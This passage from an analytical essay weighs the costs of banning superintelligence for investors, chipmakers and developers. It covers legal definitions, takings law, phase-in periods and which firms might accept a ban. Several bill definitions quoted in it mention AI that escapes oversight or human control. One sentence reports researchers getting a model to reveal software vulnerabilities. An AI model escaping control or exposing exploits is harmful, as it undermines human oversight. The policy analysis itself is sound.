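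Such skills tend to improve along with ordinary products. A model that is better at finding and fixing software flaws is usually better at exploiting them, and a good sales agent knows how to persuade people and make money. The bill would require developers to filter their training data and avoid rewarding the forbidden skills, but the rules would also have to cover harmless abilities that tend to improve the forbidden ones. A developer might therefore be allowed to sell its current model in Britain but not to train a better one there. For its shareholders, a similar law in every major country would be close to the broad ban that cost 15.

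Existing products could also be restricted. If the Home Secretary thought one of the skills was approaching a dangerous level, they could order a developer to restrict a system for six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told a reporter that a ban could leave "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched, according to California Insider. But developers earn most of their money from general-purpose models.

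Chipmakers would do better. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are and what they use it for, which costs little compared with a halt to construction. But the bill's ban on automated AI research includes AI that designs AI chips without a person approving each main stage, so a company like Nvidia would have to keep its engineers in charge. Leahy and Alfour also suggest export controls against countries that build data centres above a certain level. If a chipmaker supported ControlAI because it spares data centres, some of its customers might later come under those controls.

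### Could investors trust the line?

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* contains a second British definition of superintelligence, and Congress Docket summarises one from a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
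| ControlAI's UK bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities |
| UK "kill switch" amendment | AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape oversight and upset international stability |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI that can act on its own for long periods, with superhuman cognitive performance |

An investor would want to know before a training run whether the resulting model will be legal. None of these definitions makes that easy, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that no clear test separates superintelligence from current AI. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take frontier models off the market.

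Kaplan's conclusion is too strong. Laws often set limits on things that vary continuously, such as a driver's speed or blood alcohol. But a speed limit works because everyone can measure speed, and legislators can set it low without banning driving. A low limit on AI would prohibit useful products, while a high one might take effect too late to stop a dangerous system.

The Sanders–Casar bill sets a low threshold for what it bans. According to Reason, it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. Because the ban includes funding, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, an investor could face prison for backing an ordinary frontier developer,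 which gives investors a strong reason to unite against the bill.

Even a well-drafted narrow ban would cost more if investors doubted it would stay narrow. If they saw a 25% chance that regulators or courts would apply it to all stronger models, the example company's expected loss would rise from 2.8 to 5.9. At about 39%, the expected loss would match that of a ten-year pause.

A limit on training compute would be easier to trust, because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training it. Anthropic (2026) recommends safety rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But the company expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make sense. If dangerous models do come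 to need less compute, a fixed limit would miss some small dangerous models while still restricting some large harmless ones.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would avoid defining superintelligence. In a debate summarised in Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, he proposed that companies show that a system will not overthrow the government, escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Drug companies must similarly prove that their products are safe, and investors still finance them. However, drug companies know which trials they must run, whereas nobody has yet agreed on a trial that would show that an AI could not overthrow a government. Tegmark's scheme would also be a conditional ban, since a company that passed could go ahead.

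In November 2026, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and said it might win Republican votes, Reason reports. A company can tell more easily whether its AI is doing research unsupervised than whether the result will be superintelligent. Amodei has asked for a law against AI building its successors without human involvement, so Anthropic might accept some version of Casar's bill.

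It is hard to decide how much human involvement is enough. ControlAI's bill allows AI research if a person specifies or approves its aims and methods before each main stage. For hacking and the other precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on automated research has no such wording, so a company could pay someone to approve whatever the AI suggested.

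Regulators could also give binding advance rulings, as tax authorities do. A developer would describe its next model, and the regulator would promise to treat it as legal for, say, three years. That would reassure investors more than a better definition could, but if the regulator misjudged the model, the government would have to allow it until the ruling expired.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, so the owner of a seized data centre would have a strong claim. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would consider options including nationalisation, which would almost certainly require payment.

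A ban on an unbuilt product, by contrast, lets the company keep everything it owns. Courts treat most such laws as regulation and rarely order compensation. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court said judges should consider how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. A year later, in *Andrus v. Allard*, it upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers and called the loss of future profits "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim".

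A permanent ban could slightly strengthen a company's claim for compensation. In *Lucas* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state must usually compensate a landowner if a permanent rule removes all the economic value of the land. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, partly because the land would recover its value. But a data centre that can still serve customers has not lost all its value. The Court also said in *Lucas* that owners of property other than land should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

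A developer with a nearly finished model might have a better claim to compensation if a new law ordered the model destroyed, since the model was legal when the company trained it. ControlAI's bill has no compensation clause. Under the bill, courts would confiscate models, data and hardware after a conviction, and governments do not normally pay for property they confiscate for a crime.

Congress could compensate companies anyway. Suppose the broad ban costs the example company 15, of which 3 is the verifiable loss on specialised equipment and cancelled contracts. If the government paid that 3, the company would still lose 12, and in the contest model it would spend only 11% less on lobbying. Compensation would reduce opposition more among lenders, neoclouds and equipment suppliers, whose losses consist largely of contracts and hardware.

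To win over shareholders, the government would have to pay for profits that might never exist. The Anthropic investor in the earlier example, who was betting on superintelligence, would ask for $1 trillion. Another shareholder in the same company might expect no profit from superintelligence, but would have an incentive to claim otherwise once the government offered to pay. A generous scheme could encourage people to start superintelligence projects so that they would be paid to stop.

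### Early passage and phase-in periods

A ban costs a company less if it passes before the company has spent its money. Suppose a data centre for training a superintelligence costs 10 to build, would be worth 12 when finished, and could be sold for 3 if such training were banned. A ban before construction costs the company the 2 it would have made in profit, while a ban after construction costs it 9, the gap between the data centre's value and its sale price. By then, the company also has workers, lenders and local politicians on its side. An early ban would also weaken claims for compensation, since anyone who invested afterwards could hardly say that the law upset their expectations.

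It is too late to pass a ban before much of the industry commits its money, because Anthropic and the five largest technology companies have already promised trillions of dollars. But most of that money pays for equipment that can also run ordinary models, so a narrow ban would leave much of the equipment's value intact. Investors have committed far less to projects that would have no use under such a ban, and a legislature would face fewer of these investors if it acted now than if it waited.

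The case for waiting is that early laws may be bad. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's risks would take or how to test for them, so laws written then could well have been ineffective. Vague early drafting would also leave investors unsure of a ban's scope, and that uncertainty makes a narrow ban expensive.

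Legislators could instead pass the ban now and delay its start. The table assumes the example company grows at 8% a year until a broad ban takes effect and at 2% afterwards. The last column assumes a chip works for five years and the ban leaves it with no other use.

| Notice before the ban starts | Developer's loss | Share of a new chip's working life lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100% |
| 2 years | 13.8 | 60% |
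| 5 years | 12.3 | 0% |
| 12 years, as for cars in the EU | 9.3 | 0% |

Five years' notice would fully protect the chip's owner but reduce the developer's loss by less than a fifth, because most of a growing company's value comes from profits beyond those five years. A phase-in would therefore do more for neoclouds and their lenders than for Anthropic's shareholders.

Delaying the start of a ban could also defeat its purpose. A developer that reached superintelligence a month before the deadline might make the ban pointless, whereas a carmaker that sells more petrol cars before a 2035 ban only adds to pollution. A deadline would give every developer a reason to hurry. ControlAI's bill would take effect only three months after becoming law. A safer compromise might ban the most dangerous work immediately and phase in the record-keeping and other costs that fall on suppliers.

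### Would companies prefer a final answer?

A permanent rule would let people make other plans. Researchers could take other jobs, funds could invest in something else, and landowners could stop holding sites for data centres. During a pause, a company may keep paying staff and maintaining equipment so that it can restart, even if the pause is never lifted.

This argument fails if the ban and the pause cover the same things. During a pause, a company can still move on by selling its equipment and investing elsewhere. It would be no worse off than under a ban and would still have a chance to return if the pause ended. This is why investors generally prefer some chance of recovery to none. The exception is a company whose rivals all keep their teams ready, because it must do the same or risk falling behind when the pause ends.

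Certainty could matter more in a choice between a broad pause and a narrow ban. The two-year pause cost the example company 2.5, slightly less than the narrow ban. If keeping its researchers and machines ready costs 0.5 a year, the cost of the pause rises by about 0.8, to 3.3. The company should then prefer the narrow ban, provided it trusts the ban's boundary.

Anthropic wanted any pause to specify in advance what would end it. A permanent ban would not need such conditions, but someone would still have to decide whether it covered each new model, and companies could spend years arguing about that.

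### Likely accepters and likely holdouts

Companies that sell business software have some reason to accept a narrow ban on superintelligence. It would not prohibit anything they sell, and superintelligence could replace their products. *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, from the Australian business school publication UNSW BusinessThink, argues that none of AI's present benefits in medicine, science or education needed superintelligence. But software companies have made no prominent statement in favour of a ban. Ordinary AI already threatens many of their products, so a narrow ban would not protect them from their most immediate competition.

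The hyperscalers have profitable cloud, advertising or retail businesses that do not depend on superintelligence, but their investments in AI developers could still give them a reason to oppose a ban. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 and committed up to $25 billion more. Gains on that investment accounted for more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit, according to Fortune (2026). A ban that lowered Anthropic's valuation would reduce those gains.

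Amazon has nevertheless helped bring about a restriction on Anthropic. Fortune cites reports that Amazon's researchers got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal software vulnerabilities and took the finding to the White House, which then imposed export controls. The researchers may simply have been alarmed, but Amazon also sells rival models. Its reaction to a ban could be similarly mixed, depending on which of its investments would lose most.

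Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who promised a "humanist" kind that would serve people and stay within limits. He said the next month that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. A ban only on uncontrollable systems would fit that promise, while a ban on everything smarter than people would end the team's work.

The companies most likely to keep resisting are those that name superintelligence as their purpose. Safe Superintelligence announced itself in 2024 with "one goal and one product", and a ban would rule out both. Miotti (2026) notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Sam Altman has described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. OpenAI could survive a narrow ban by selling ChatGPT, but it would have to give up its stated aim.

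Meta's position depends on what it means by "superintelligence". In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. If he means a very good assistant, ControlAI's definition might not cover it. Companies could also drop the word and carry on with the same research. Leahy and Alfour already accuse Anthropic of using "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a euphemism.

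### Would a ban that companies accept still work?

Companies might accept a ban so narrow that it hardly affects them, but such a ban would leave them free to build larger data centres and develop better algorithms until they were close to building superintelligence.

Leahy and Alfour give figures that support this objection, although they use them to argue against data centre bans. Training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 at the time, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. That is a fall of roughly 60% a year over seven years, partly because hardware got cheaper. If the cost of a forbidden project fell as fast, one that needed $100 billion today would need $1 billion in about five years. Many more companies and governments could then afford to break the ban, and inspectors would find them harder to spot.

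Miotti accepts that time is short. He thinks a ban is enforceable now because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But he warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that no one could monitor it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research, while people keep using today's AI. Such an agreement would be much harder to evade, but it would also stop most of the growth that developers' shareholders are paying for, so their opposition would return.

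Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that even an imperfect law would cut off money and staff. Few pension funds would finance a project that was a serious crime, and few researchers would risk prison to work on it. A secret project would struggle to match a company that can hire openly and raise billions from the public. This reply is convincing for the next few years, while superintelligence still seems to need enormous sums, but it weakens as costs fall.

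They can also treat the narrow ban as a first step, which legislators could tighten as evidence of danger grew. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK should first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. But investors can foresee the tightening. If they were sure that a narrow ban would become a broad one within two years, it would cost the example company about 14, nearly as much as an immediate broad ban.

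Legislators could write the law so that stricter rules apply only after a published trigger, such as a certain number of countries joining a treaty. ControlAI would handle precursors in roughly this way. Companies that doubted China would ever join might accept this, because they would expect the stricter rules never to apply. A company that thought the treaty might take effect would have to fight the law at the start.
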